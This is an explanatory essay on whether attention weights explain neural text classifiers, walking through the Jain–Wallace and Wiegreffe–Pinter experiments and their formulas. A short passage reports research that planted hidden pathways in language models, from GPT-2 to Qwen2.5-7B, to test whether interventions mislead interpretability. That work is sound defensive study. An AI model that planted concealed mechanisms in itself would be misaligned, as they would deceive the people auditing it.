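# Attention weights as explanations once separated from the parameters that compute them

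## What are attention weights, and what computes them?

An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one position in a text receives when a neural network averages its internal states. For a twenty-word film review, the network computes twenty weights, which sum to 1 and together form the review's attention distribution. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the technique for translation from English into French. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. With attention, the network computes a new average with different weights for each output word, so it no longer has to fit the whole sentence into one vector.

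Attention soon spread to most language networks, and people began reading the weights as reasons for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that reading by replacing the learned weights of trained text models with very different ones, and found that predictions often hardly changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, answered that such a swap removes what made the weights explanatory, since the model was trained to compute the original ones. Both teams used nearly the same small network, and much of their dispute depends on how its parts connect.

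### The 2019 text classifier, step by step

The network sorts a text into one of two classes, such as positive or negative film reviews. Each word in its vocabulary has a vector called an embedding, which holds 300 numbers in most of Jain and Wallace's models. The network looks up the embedding of each word and passes the sequence to a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads one word at a time and updates a running state, with trained gates that control how much of the old state it keeps. The bidirectional version uses one LSTM that reads from left to right and another that reads from right to left, and joins their two states at position t to form the hidden state hₜ.

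Next comes the attention module, the trained parameters that turn hidden states into an attention distribution. It gives each position a score. In the additive form, which goes back to Bahdanau and colleagues, the score is

sₜ = v · tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q)

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices and v a vector, all of them trained, and tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Q is the query, a vector against which the module compares each hidden state. In question answering, Q encodes the question. A lone film review comes with no question, so Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, leave the query out, while Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, use a trained vector that is the same for every text in their dot-product version. That form is simpler:

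sₜ = hₜ · Q / √m

where m is the length of the hidden state. Jain and Wallace got broadly similar results with both forms.

A softmax function then converts the scores into weights:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose the text is "superb but slow" and the three scores are 2, 0 and 1. The weights come out at about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The network uses them to average the hidden states, and an output layer with parameters θ turns the average into a probability:

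c = Σₜ αₜhₜ  and  ŷ = σ(θ · c)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. (A constant that the output layer may add makes no difference here.)

Tutek and Šnajder point out that the output layer could rate each hidden state separately, take the weighted average of the ratings, and get the same result, since θ · c equals Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ). If the hidden states of "superb but slow" have ratings of 3, 1 and −1, their weighted average is about 1.8, and the predicted probability of a positive review is 0.86.

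### Two routes from input to output

A word in this network affects the output in two ways. It shapes the hidden states that go into the average, which one can call the content route. The same hidden states also feed the attention module, which computes the weights for the average: the weight route. The routes meet at the weighted sum, and the product rule of calculus separates them. A small change to a word changes c by

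dc = Σₜ αₜ dhₜ + Σₜ hₜ dαₜ

with the content route in the first sum and the weight route in the second.

The embeddings and the LSTM's parameters lie on both the weight route and the content route. The attention module's parameters, v, W₁ and W₂ (and Q, where it is a trained vector), lie on the weight route alone, and θ comes after the two routes join. No parameter lies on the content route alone, so training cannot change what the network averages without also changing what the attention module receives. The network computes the attention weights anew for each text. They are not parameters, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) stress in *On Identifiability in Transformers*.

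Training adjusts all these parameters together. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards from the error in the output to find how a small change in each parameter would reduce it. For the score at position t, the relevant slope is

∂(θ · c)/∂sₜ = αₜ(θ · hₜ − θ · c)

On a positive review, training raises the score of any position whose hidden state has a better rating than the current average and lowers the rest. These changes depend on the current LSTM and output layer. The LSTM and output layer depend in turn on the attention module, because the correction to a hidden state along the content route is proportional to its attention weight, so a position with a weight near zero receives almost no correction by that route.

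### Attention in transformers

Most current language models use the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, which uses attention without an LSTM. Trained matrices turn the hidden state at each position into a query, a key and a value. The network compares a position's query with the keys of the positions it can attend to, applies softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average the values. For all positions at once, the formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. Each such calculation is called a head. The original model has eight heads per layer, each with its own matrices, and its encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) has six layers. Each position in the encoder therefore has 48 attention distributions, whereas the 2019 classifier has one for the whole text. Every layer after the first averages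 vectors that already combine information from multiple positions.

### Why people read the weights as reasons

Bahdanau and colleagues published some of the earliest displays of attention weights. Each was a grid with English words along one side and French words along the other, and the brightness of each cell showed the weight. In one grid, the weight for "zone" correctly fell on "Area" rather than on the two English words before it. A reader who knows both languages can check such a grid. For classifiers, the usual display became a heatmap, which shades each word of the text by its attention weight, and readers have no equivalent way to check it.

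People had reasonable grounds for reading attention weights as explanations. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) point out that the weights link the input to the rest of the network and that training shapes them for the task. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that their design might also make models more interpretable. Jain and Wallace show how natural this reading feels with a scathing film review, to which their model gave a positive score of only 0.01. The heatmap highlights the word "waste", and a reader can easily conclude that "waste" produced the verdict. One of the two researchers had presented attention as a source of interpretability in his earlier work.

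But the weight at that position belongs to a hidden state, which the LSTM computed from the whole review, so Tutek and Šnajder describe it as a weight on the word in context. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, estimated how strongly each input word influences each hidden state, and scored the spread of that influence from 0 (one word has all of it) to 1 (all words have equal shares). Scores for bidirectional LSTMs with softmax attention averaged 0.71 on the IMDb collection of film reviews and 0.93 on the short sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For a review of 179 words, the average length in IMDb, a score of 0.71 is equivalent to about forty words sharing the influence equally.

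A related symptom is that the hidden states of one text point in similar directions. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how closely these states align with their average, on a scale where 1 means that all point in the same direction. Their LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77 across the datasets. The score on IMDb was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions.

The evidence from transformers is more mixed. Brunner and colleagues studied the twelve-layer transformer BERT and estimated that a word's median contribution to the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. But in the last layers the word was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions, and a simple trained mapping could identify the right word from the final hidden state 93% of the time. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into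 Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) also reports little mixing when the analysis covers the whole attention block instead of just the weights, which suggests that context enters gradually.

Even when the word "waste" can be clearly recovered from a hidden state, most of what that vector contributes to the verdict can come from neighbouring words. A large weight there shows only that the hidden state, rather than the word itself, had a large share in the average.

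### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heatmap can look right and still fail as an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation may be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used.

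To measure faithfulness, researchers have defined it in different ways. For Mohankumar and colleagues, attention is faithful if a higher weight implies a greater impact on the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder ask that most of the weight fall on words that a human reader would judge relevant to the decision. This second criterion mixes plausibility with faithfulness, because a model may well rely on words that no sensible reader would pick. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement to evaluate faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

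### Changing the weights and measuring the effect

The alternative is to intervene on the network, which means setting one variable to a chosen value and letting only its effects change. If an experimenter sets the attention distribution by hand, the weighted sum and the output may change, but the hidden states don't, because the network computes them earlier. Deleting a word, by contrast, changes the hidden states and, through them, the attention weights.

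Setting the weights by hand treats them as a primitive, a quantity one can vary without regard to what produces it. The output is then a function F(h, α) of two independent inputs, the hidden states and the weights. In the trained model, the attention module computes the weights from the hidden states, α = A(h), so the output is F(h, A(h)). Jain and Wallace treat the weights as a primitive, and describe one of their calculations as treating attention as "a separate input to the network". Wiegreffe and Pinter reject this view under the heading "Attention Distribution is not a Primitive".

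Both pairs use the same two yardsticks. Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far a prediction has moved, as half the summed absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

With two classes this is simply the change in the probability of either one. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two attention distributions are. It compares each of them with their midpoint ᾱ = (α₁ + α₂)/2:

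JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ ᾱ) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ ᾱ)

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ/qₜ). JSD is 0 for identical distributions. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, which it reaches when the two distributions put their weight on entirely different positions.

In "superb but slow", swapping the weights of "superb" and "slow" gives a JSD of about 0.10. With the earlier ratings of 3, 1 and −1, the swap lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.86 to 0.54, a TVD of 0.32. If the LSTM has instead mixed the context so thoroughly that the three hidden states have ratings of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.8, the same swap has the same JSD but lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, a TVD of 0.02.

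## What happened when learned attention weights were replaced?

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested the first expectation by correlating attention weights with those measures, and the second by replacing the attention weights in trained models.

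"Attention is not Explanation" reports experiments on models trained for three kinds of task. The first is classification into two classes, with seven datasets. The IMDb reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) are sorted into positive and negative. The other five are tweets that may mention a bad reaction to a drug, newsgroup posts on baseball or hockey, news articles on world affairs or business, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries. For one set of summaries, the model decides whether the patient has a diagnosis of diabetes, and for the other, whether the patient's anaemia is chronic or acute. The second task is question answering, which uses CNN news articles and three bAbI tasks in which the model must combine one, two or three statements from a very simple story. The third is natural language inference, which uses the sentence pairs in SNLI. The model decides whether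 the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

Each task had three versions of the encoder, the part of the network that turns embeddings into hidden states. The first was the bidirectional LSTM, which is the version the firm conclusions are about. The second was a convolutional network, which computes each hidden state from windows of up to seven words. The third and simplest, the averaging encoder, passes each embedding through a single trained layer, so each hidden state contains information only about its own word.

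### Shuffling the weights

In the first replacement test, a trained model computes the hidden states, attention weights and prediction for a text from the test set. Jain and Wallace then randomly shuffle the weights across positions, and the output layer computes a new prediction from the original hidden states and the shuffled weights. They do this 100 times per text, measure the TVD from the original prediction each time and record the median. Their pseudocode includes the note "h is not changed", where h is the hidden states. The parameters also stay fixed, and the attention module is not used again after it produces the original weights.

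If a model's prediction depends on the word with most of the attention weight, moving that weight to other words should usually change the prediction. For many texts, the prediction hardly changed, even when the largest weight was high. In the scathing review whose heatmap highlights "waste", the median change in the prediction was 0.006.

The Diabetes dataset was an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal when the model predicted diabetes, but much less when it did not. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, and that the prediction changes sharply when those words lose their weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to a second case in the same results, where random shuffling did little to change the answers on the CNN articles, the most open-ended of the tasks.

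### Searching for the most different weights

A random shuffle is unlikely to hit on the most different heatmap that still fits, so the second test searches for it. The search looks for k substitute distributions at once, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, and maximises

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + 1/(k(k−1)) · Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) ≤ ε for every i

where α̂ is the learned distribution, ŷ the original prediction and ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ the prediction under the i-th substitute. The first sum rewards distance from the learned weights. The second rewards distance between the substitutes, so that the search doesn't return the same one k times. Jain and Wallace set the tolerance ε at 0.01 for text classification. For question answering they allowed 0.05, because there are many more possible answers and small changes to each can add up to a large TVD.

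In practice they used a standard optimiser and replaced the limit with a heavy penalty on any TVD above ε. Some substitutes could still exceed the limit, so they counted only those within it and recorded the largest JSD among them.

The search for substitute attention weights runs independently for each text, so no single set of attention parameters has to produce the substitutes for more than one text.

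For many texts, the search found substitutes with a JSD near the ceiling of 0.69. This was only slightly harder when the learned distribution concentrated on a single word. In the "waste" review, the substitute highlighted "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace comment that "both waste and was cannot simultaneously be responsible". For an SST sentence that calls a film "meandering" and "ultimately disappointing", the substitute changed the output by 0.005.

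Diabetes was again the exception. The search found only fairly similar distributions for positive predictions, and very different ones for negative predictions.

Two heatmaps can have a high JSD and still highlight the same word. In one bAbI example, the story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The substitute weights changed the output by only 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that in the question-answering examples, the substitute weights fall on another occurrence of the correct word. JSD compares positions, so moving all the weight from one "garden" to the other gives the maximum JSD, even though both heatmaps highlight the same answer.

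### Why other weights fit so easily

A text with three positions is enough to see how a substitute can work. Let the output layer rate the three hidden states at 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0, and let the learned weights be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The output score is the weighted average of the ratings:

0.8 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 1.69

Now take all the weight off the first position and use 0, 0.928 and 0.072:

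0 × 2.0 + 0.928 × 1.9 + 0.072 × (−1.0) ≈ 1.69

Both distributions give a probability of about 0.84, but the JSD between them is about 0.47, and the heatmap now highlights the second word instead of the first. The possible substitutes form a continuous line from this one to another with weights of about 0.897, 0 and 0.103, and any mixture of the two gives the same score.

A text of T words has T weights, and because they sum to 1, only T − 1 of them are free. A prediction between two classes fixes one number, the output score, which leaves T − 2 directions in which the weights can change without changing the prediction. That is one direction in the example, where T is 3, and 177 for an average IMDb review of 179 words. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point about the 179 weights and the single output, and add that searching separately for every text greatly increases the freedom. A question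 with many possible answers fixes more numbers, which fits their observation that the CNN answers were harder to disturb.

Brunner and colleagues proved a stricter version for transformers. They required the whole averaged vector to stay the same, which guarantees the same output whatever the later layers do with it. If the text has T tokens (words or pieces of words) and the vector has d numbers, the weights can still change in at least T − d − 1 independent directions when T is large enough. A head in BERT averages vectors of 64 numbers, so for a text of 128 tokens there are at least 63 such directions. Softmax gives every position a weight above zero, so the weights can always change slightly in these directions without becoming negative.

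How far the weights can move depends on the ratings. Suppose the three ratings were 2.0, −1.0 and −1.0, with the same learned weights. The score is now 1.4, and only a weight of 0.8 on the first position can produce it. The remaining 0.2 can be split in any way between the other two positions, but no exact substitute has a JSD above about 0.04. A discharge summary with one decisive mention of diabetes would behave like this, if Jain and Wallace's conjecture is right. The first set of ratings resembles a review with two damning passages. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) note that a film review can contain several passages, any one of which would be enough for the verdict if it received high attention.

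The two sets of ratings also show that the median change can be small even when some shuffles reverse the verdict. With ratings of 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0, a third of all shuffles leave the large weight where it was, and a third move it to the second position, which changes the probability by only 0.009. The remaining third move it to the last position, which lowers the probability from 0.84 to 0.40 and reverses the verdict. The median change is still 0.009. With ratings of 2.0, −1.0 and −1.0, two thirds of shuffles reverse the verdict, and the median change is 0.47. A low median therefore means that at least half of the shuffles did little, but some of the others may still have changed the prediction completely.

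Confident predictions make the test even easier to pass, because σ is nearly flat at its ends. An output of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6. A tolerance of 0.01 allows any output up to 0.02, so a substitute for the "waste" review only had to keep the score below about −3.9. At an output of 0.5, the same tolerance would allow the score to move by only about 0.04 in either direction.

### The part played by context

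Context mixing makes substitute weights even easier to find. A weighted average always falls between the lowest and highest ratings. If the LSTM mixes the words in "superb but slow" so thoroughly that their ratings are 2.3, 2.1 and 1.8, every possible attention distribution gives a probability from 0.86 to 0.91.

Mohankumar and colleagues tested this account by changing the encoder. They trained LSTMs with a penalty for hidden states of the same text that pointed in similar directions. On IMDb, the hidden states' alignment with their average fell from 0.69 to 0.08, the random level, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights, as Jain and Wallace had done, changed these models' outputs significantly but had little effect on ordinary LSTMs on several datasets. Much of the insensitivity to shuffling therefore comes from the hidden states an ordinary LSTM produces,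 and a different encoder with the same kind of attention can remove it.

Similar hidden-state directions do not fully explain the results, however. Mohankumar and colleagues' ordinary LSTM scored 0.61 on Diabetes, not far below its 0.69 on IMDb, yet Jain and Wallace found that positive predictions on Diabetes did depend on the weights. Hidden states can be similar in most respects and still differ in the one direction that the output layer uses for its ratings.

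### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

In the correlation tests, which don't require replacing the learned weights, Jain and Wallace compared those weights for each text with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the word's input to the network changes slightly. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the network is run again without the word.

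They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. The table gives their average τ values, with one figure per class where they reported the classes separately.

| Dataset | Average length | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradients |
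|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Drug reactions | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| World or business | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
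| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one fact | 8 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three facts | 421 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 |

On IMDb, a τ of 0.37 means the LSTM's attention weights and the gradients put about 68 of every 100 word pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50. The correlation is statistically significant for nearly every IMDb review but for under 60% of SST sentences. Jain and Wallace attribute such differences mostly to length, since longer texts have more words to compare. They describe the relation as real but weak, and warn that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth for importance either.

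Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing, but τ probably understates the agreement. It counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which both words have almost no weight. If ten words of a 179-word review hold nearly all the attention, pairs among the other 169 words still make up 89% of all pairs, and their order is close to noise. In a 2023 talk with Wiegreffe, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain conceded that this long tail of low-weight words can artificially lower the scores.

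Mohankumar and colleagues instead used Pearson correlation, which accounts for the size of the values. For their own LSTMs, the correlation between weights and gradients was 0.80 on IMDb and 0.72 on the baseball-or-hockey dataset, which had the lowest τ in the table, but only 0.43 on Amazon product reviews and 0.16 on the bAbI task with two facts. So the tail explains much of the weak agreement on some datasets but little on others.

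### The term that the gradients leave out

The content route and the weight route each contribute a term to the gradient for a word xₜ. With rⱼ = θ · hⱼ for the rating of position j and z = Σⱼ αⱼrⱼ for the output score, the gradient is:

∂z/∂xₜ = Σⱼ αⱼ ∂rⱼ/∂xₜ + Σⱼ rⱼ ∂αⱼ/∂xₜ

Jain and Wallace cut the gradient calculation at the attention module, so their gradient measurements, like their tests with substitute weights, take the attention weights as given, ignoring how the model computes them. They argued that this was the natural choice because a heatmap displays one particular set of weights, and they wanted to know how much the output would change if one altered a word slightly "while paying the same amount of attention to said word".

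The three-position example shows roughly how much the dropped second term can matter. If a small change to each word moves that word's own attention score by the same amount and leaves the others alone, the term is proportional to αₜ(rₜ − z). With ratings of 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0 and the learned weights, this expression equals 0.25, 0.02 and −0.27. By this measure the third position has the largest effect, although it receives only a tenth of the attention, because a little more weight on its strongly negative hidden state lowers the score considerably.

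Even so, the missing term is unlikely to be the main reason for the low correlations. Leave-one-out reruns the whole network, so it includes both routes, yet on most of the datasets it correlates with attention no more strongly than the gradients do.

The first term also helps to explain why the correlation is so much higher with the averaging encoder. There, each position's rating depends only on its own word, so the sum reduces to αₜ ∂rₜ/∂xₜ. The attention weight is a factor in the measure that Jain and Wallace compare it with, so a high correlation should be expected. In the LSTM, a word also affects the ratings of other positions, so its gradient includes their weights as well as its own. The drop in correlation from 0.65 to 0.37 on IMDb at least partly reflects this context mixing.

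Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the full gradient, with both terms, for a classifier with one layer of transformer attention. With a single head and the symbols used above, their result is

∂z/∂xₜ = αₜ ∂rₜ/∂xₜ + αₜ(rₜ − z) ∂sₜ/∂xₜ

where sₜ is the attention score. Both terms contain αₜ, which they say can explain some of the correlation between gradients and attention. But both also depend on the output layer, through the ratings, and a heatmap leaves that layer out. A word can have a large weight and push the prediction down, or have no effect at all because the output layer gives its hidden state a rating of zero. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to deeper models.

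### From the experiments to the conclusion

In the 2023 talk, Jain summed up the replacement experiments by saying that attention distributions do not uniquely characterise why a model made a prediction. He also said that he and Wallace had assumed that any explanation must be faithful, without making this clear enough. With that assumption in place, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If an attention distribution explains a prediction, the words with large weights are responsible for it.
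2. If those words are responsible, moving the weight to very different words should change the prediction.
3. If the prediction stays the same, the new distribution is as plausible an explanation as the learned one.
4. For many texts, with the hidden states and all parameters held fixed, a very different distribution does leave the prediction practically the same.
5. The two heatmaps name different words, and these cannot both be responsible.
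6. So the learned weights do not tell us which words were responsible.

The experiments establish the fourth step for many texts, though not for positive predictions on Diabetes. The other steps are assumptions about explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute the third because the model was trained to compute the learned weights and not the substitute weights. They also dispute the fifth because they see no reason why a prediction should have only one explanation.

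After Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised the paper in a blog post, Jain and Wallace released a revised version that acknowledges part of the first objection. It includes the caveat that the trained attention module may score the substitute weights as unlikely. In the three-position example, the learned weights of 0.8 and 0.1 mean that the module scored the first position about 2.1 points above the second. To lower the first weight even to 0.001 and raise the second to 0.927, the module would have to score the first position about 6.8 points below the second, from the same hidden states.

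## Why would it matter that the model was trained to compute its weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter object to Jain and Wallace's substitute weights because no trained part of the model computes them. Their argument fills a single paragraph, which one can lay out in five steps:

1. The attention module computes the weights from the hidden states. Training adjusted its parameters together with those of the other layers, so the parts depend on each other.
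2. This link is the reason for reading the weights as an explanation: "the model was trained to attend to the tokens it chose".
3. A search outside the attention module produces the substitute distribution, separately for each text.
4. The substitute therefore lacks the link that gave the learned weights their claim to explain.
5. So a substitute that leaves the prediction alone is not an equally good explanation, and its existence does not count against the learned weights.

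If this argument works, it blocks Jain and Wallace's step from an unchanged prediction to an equally plausible explanation. Nobody disputes the description of the network or of the search for substitute weights. But it is unclear what the link between the weights and the parameters that compute them contributes, because the paragraph can support three claims. The first is that a network with substitute weights is no longer a trained model. The second is that the attention module could not have produced the substitutes. The third is that weights explain a prediction only because training led the model to compute them.

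### Is the altered network still a trained model?

Wiegreffe and Pinter write that detaching the weights "degrades the model itself". Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) go further in *The Logic Traps in Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretations*, arguing that a network works as a whole, so imposing attention weights on it makes the rest of the model meaningless. They write that what Jain and Wallace examined "can not even be regarded as a trained model". Bibal and colleagues conclude from this objection that anyone who changes the attention weights for an experiment should retrain the model to fit them.

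A later version of the paper by Ju and colleagues, retitled *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, groups the swap with two other experiments that replace the model under study. The comparison is a little unfair, because Jain and Wallace added no component and changed no parameter. In one of the other experiments, researchers attached an extra model that distorted the gradients without changing the predictions. In the second, they added a classifier that detects altered inputs and passes them to a different model.

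"Degrades" can hardly refer to accuracy here. The search keeps the prediction almost unchanged, so the verdict can change only for texts that were already on the borderline. Any damage must be internal, and the 2019 classifier has very little left to damage after the weighted sum: only the output layer, which works in the same way for any set of weights. When a substitute gives exactly the original score, the new average c̃ and the old average c differ only by a vector that the output layer multiplies to zero:

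θ · (c̃ − c) = 0

Researchers who experiment on current language models have a more careful version of the same worry. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines several common ways of changing a network's internal states, such as copying part of a state from one run into another, and finds that the results often lie outside the range of states that the network reaches on real inputs. For example, suppose the states reached on real inputs fill a disc of radius r. A new state that takes its horizontal coordinate from one of them and its vertical coordinate from another can lie up to 1.41r from the centre.

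Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways the network doesn't use on natural inputs. By that standard, an exact substitute in the 2019 classifier is harmless to claims about the output as a whole. They also stress that harm depends on the claim, because a change that cancels out in a sum can still alter the individual terms. People read a heatmap as a claim about individual terms, so the equation above doesn't settle whether the substitute is harmless to that reading.

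Ju and colleagues also have a better argument available than the one they make. Along the content route, a position with a weight of 0.001 receives only a thousandth of the correction it would receive during training if it had all the weight, so its rating is mostly a by-product of what the LSTM and output layer learned elsewhere. A substitute that moves all the weight to that position therefore relies on a rating that training barely corrected.

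If the ratings at positions that received little attention were meaningless, randomly shuffling the attention weights should change the predictions widely, but for many texts the median shuffle hardly changed them. The objection that these ratings are meaningless is stronger against the search for alternative weights, which can pick out whichever low-attention position happens to have a convenient rating.

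In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found a similar difference in language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. By disabling the pathways, Liu and Chen could tell which of about 1.4 million interventions had produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

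An altered state's distance from the natural ones was a poor guide to whether an intervention was misleading. On one of the two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures identified the misleading interventions worse than chance in every model. Searches optimised to produce the desired answer were a greater risk. For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the searches' successes on that task came mostly through the pathways.

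In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units behaving outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one restricted search on subject–verb agreement. The check for this can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its range. An unnatural state is therefore a reason to check an experiment, but the check may or may not find a problem. At full strength, the objection by Ju and colleagues would rule out every experiment that sets an internal variable by hand, because each one overrides something that training had fitted to the rest of the model.

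### Weights that no attention module could compute

With its present parameters, the attention module computes exactly one distribution from a given set of hidden states, so it could not produce any other, even one that differed only in the third decimal place. The claim that it could not produce the substitute distributions is therefore trivially true unless it means that no other parameter setting would produce them either.

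For a single text, some other setting of the attention parameters can usually produce a chosen set of alternative weights. In the dot-product form, the scores depend on the query, which has as many adjustable numbers as a hidden state. If a hidden state has 256 numbers, the query has more adjustable numbers than the average IMDb review has words (179). Some query can then give that review any chosen scores, as long as the hidden states are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others).

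Trouble starts with the second text. Dividing one softmax weight by another cancels the sum over all positions:

α_p / α_q = exp(s_p) / exp(s_q) = exp(s_p − s_q)

If the query is fixed, each score depends only on the parameters and the hidden state at its position. So whenever the same two hidden states occur together, their weights must have the same ratio, whatever else the text contains.

The averaging encoder gives a word the same hidden state, and so the same score, in every text. If "superb" scores 2 and "slow" scores 1, as before, the weight of "superb" is e¹, or about 2.7, times that of "slow" in every review that contains both. A longer review lowers both weights but doesn't change their ratio.

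Now suppose that separate searches return these weights for two reviews:

| | Weight of "superb" | Weight of "slow" | Required score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 0.05 | 0.90 | −2.9 |
| Second review | 0.90 | 0.05 | +2.9 |

Each row of weights is possible by itself, but no module can produce both. The same conflict can arise without any pair of words repeating. If the substitute weights are higher for "superb" than for "slow" in one review, for "slow" than for "long" in another, and for "long" than for "superb" in a third, "superb" would have to score higher than itself.

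With an averaging encoder, two occurrences of the same word in a text must receive equal weights, so the module could not move attention from one "garden" to the other in the bAbI story about Sandra.

Searching separately for each review's weights allows many more numbers to vary than training a module does. The IMDb test set in Jain and Wallace has 4,356 reviews, and a review of average length has 178 free weights, so the searches can adjust about 775,000 numbers. A module on top of an averaging encoder has at most one score for each of the 13,916 words in the vocabulary. Those scores can't all be set independently, since a dot-product module with 256 numbers in its query has only those 256 to adjust.

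In question answering, the query changes with the question, so the ratio for the same two hidden states can change too. The constraint then holds only among texts with the same question.

Context loosens it much further. An LSTM computes a different hidden state for "superb" in each review, so exact repeats are rare and the strict constraint almost never applies. A weaker one remains, because similar hidden states have similar scores. In the dot-product form, moving from one text to another can change the score difference by at most

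(‖Q‖ / √m) · (‖Δh_p‖ + ‖Δh_q‖)

where Δh_p and Δh_q are the changes in the two hidden states and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The reversal in the table changes the score difference by 5.8. If ‖Q‖/√m is 2, the two hidden states must between them move a distance of at least 2.9. The additive form has a similar limit, since tanh never changes faster than its input.

How tight this limit is depends on how much context the LSTM mixes in, which training can change. An LSTM trained for the purpose could add a signal to the hidden state of "was" that makes the module give it a large weight in some reviews and almost none in others. So for LSTMs the ratio constraint does not prove that the substitutes are impossible, but it does show that the separate searches didn't have to check whether a model could compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to test this, and concluded that the separate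 searches considerably exaggerate how easily one can manipulate attention.

Of the three claims, this one most weakens Jain and Wallace's argument, because they treat the substitute heatmap as an equally plausible explanation. This model would never produce that heatmap, and perhaps no model of its kind would produce such heatmaps across a whole dataset, so it is a weak alternative to the one the model does produce.

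The claim doesn't affect the other use of the swap, which is to measure how much the output depends on the weights. An engineer who disconnects a thermostat and runs the boiler by hand can learn how the room responds to the boiler, even at settings the thermostat would never have produced. But the engineer learns nothing about the thermostat, and a swap likewise doesn't show why "waste" received a large weight.

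### What training adds

The remaining claim is about what makes a weight explanatory. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that many weightings may lead to the same prediction, but that the model "still makes the choice" of one through its trained attention component.

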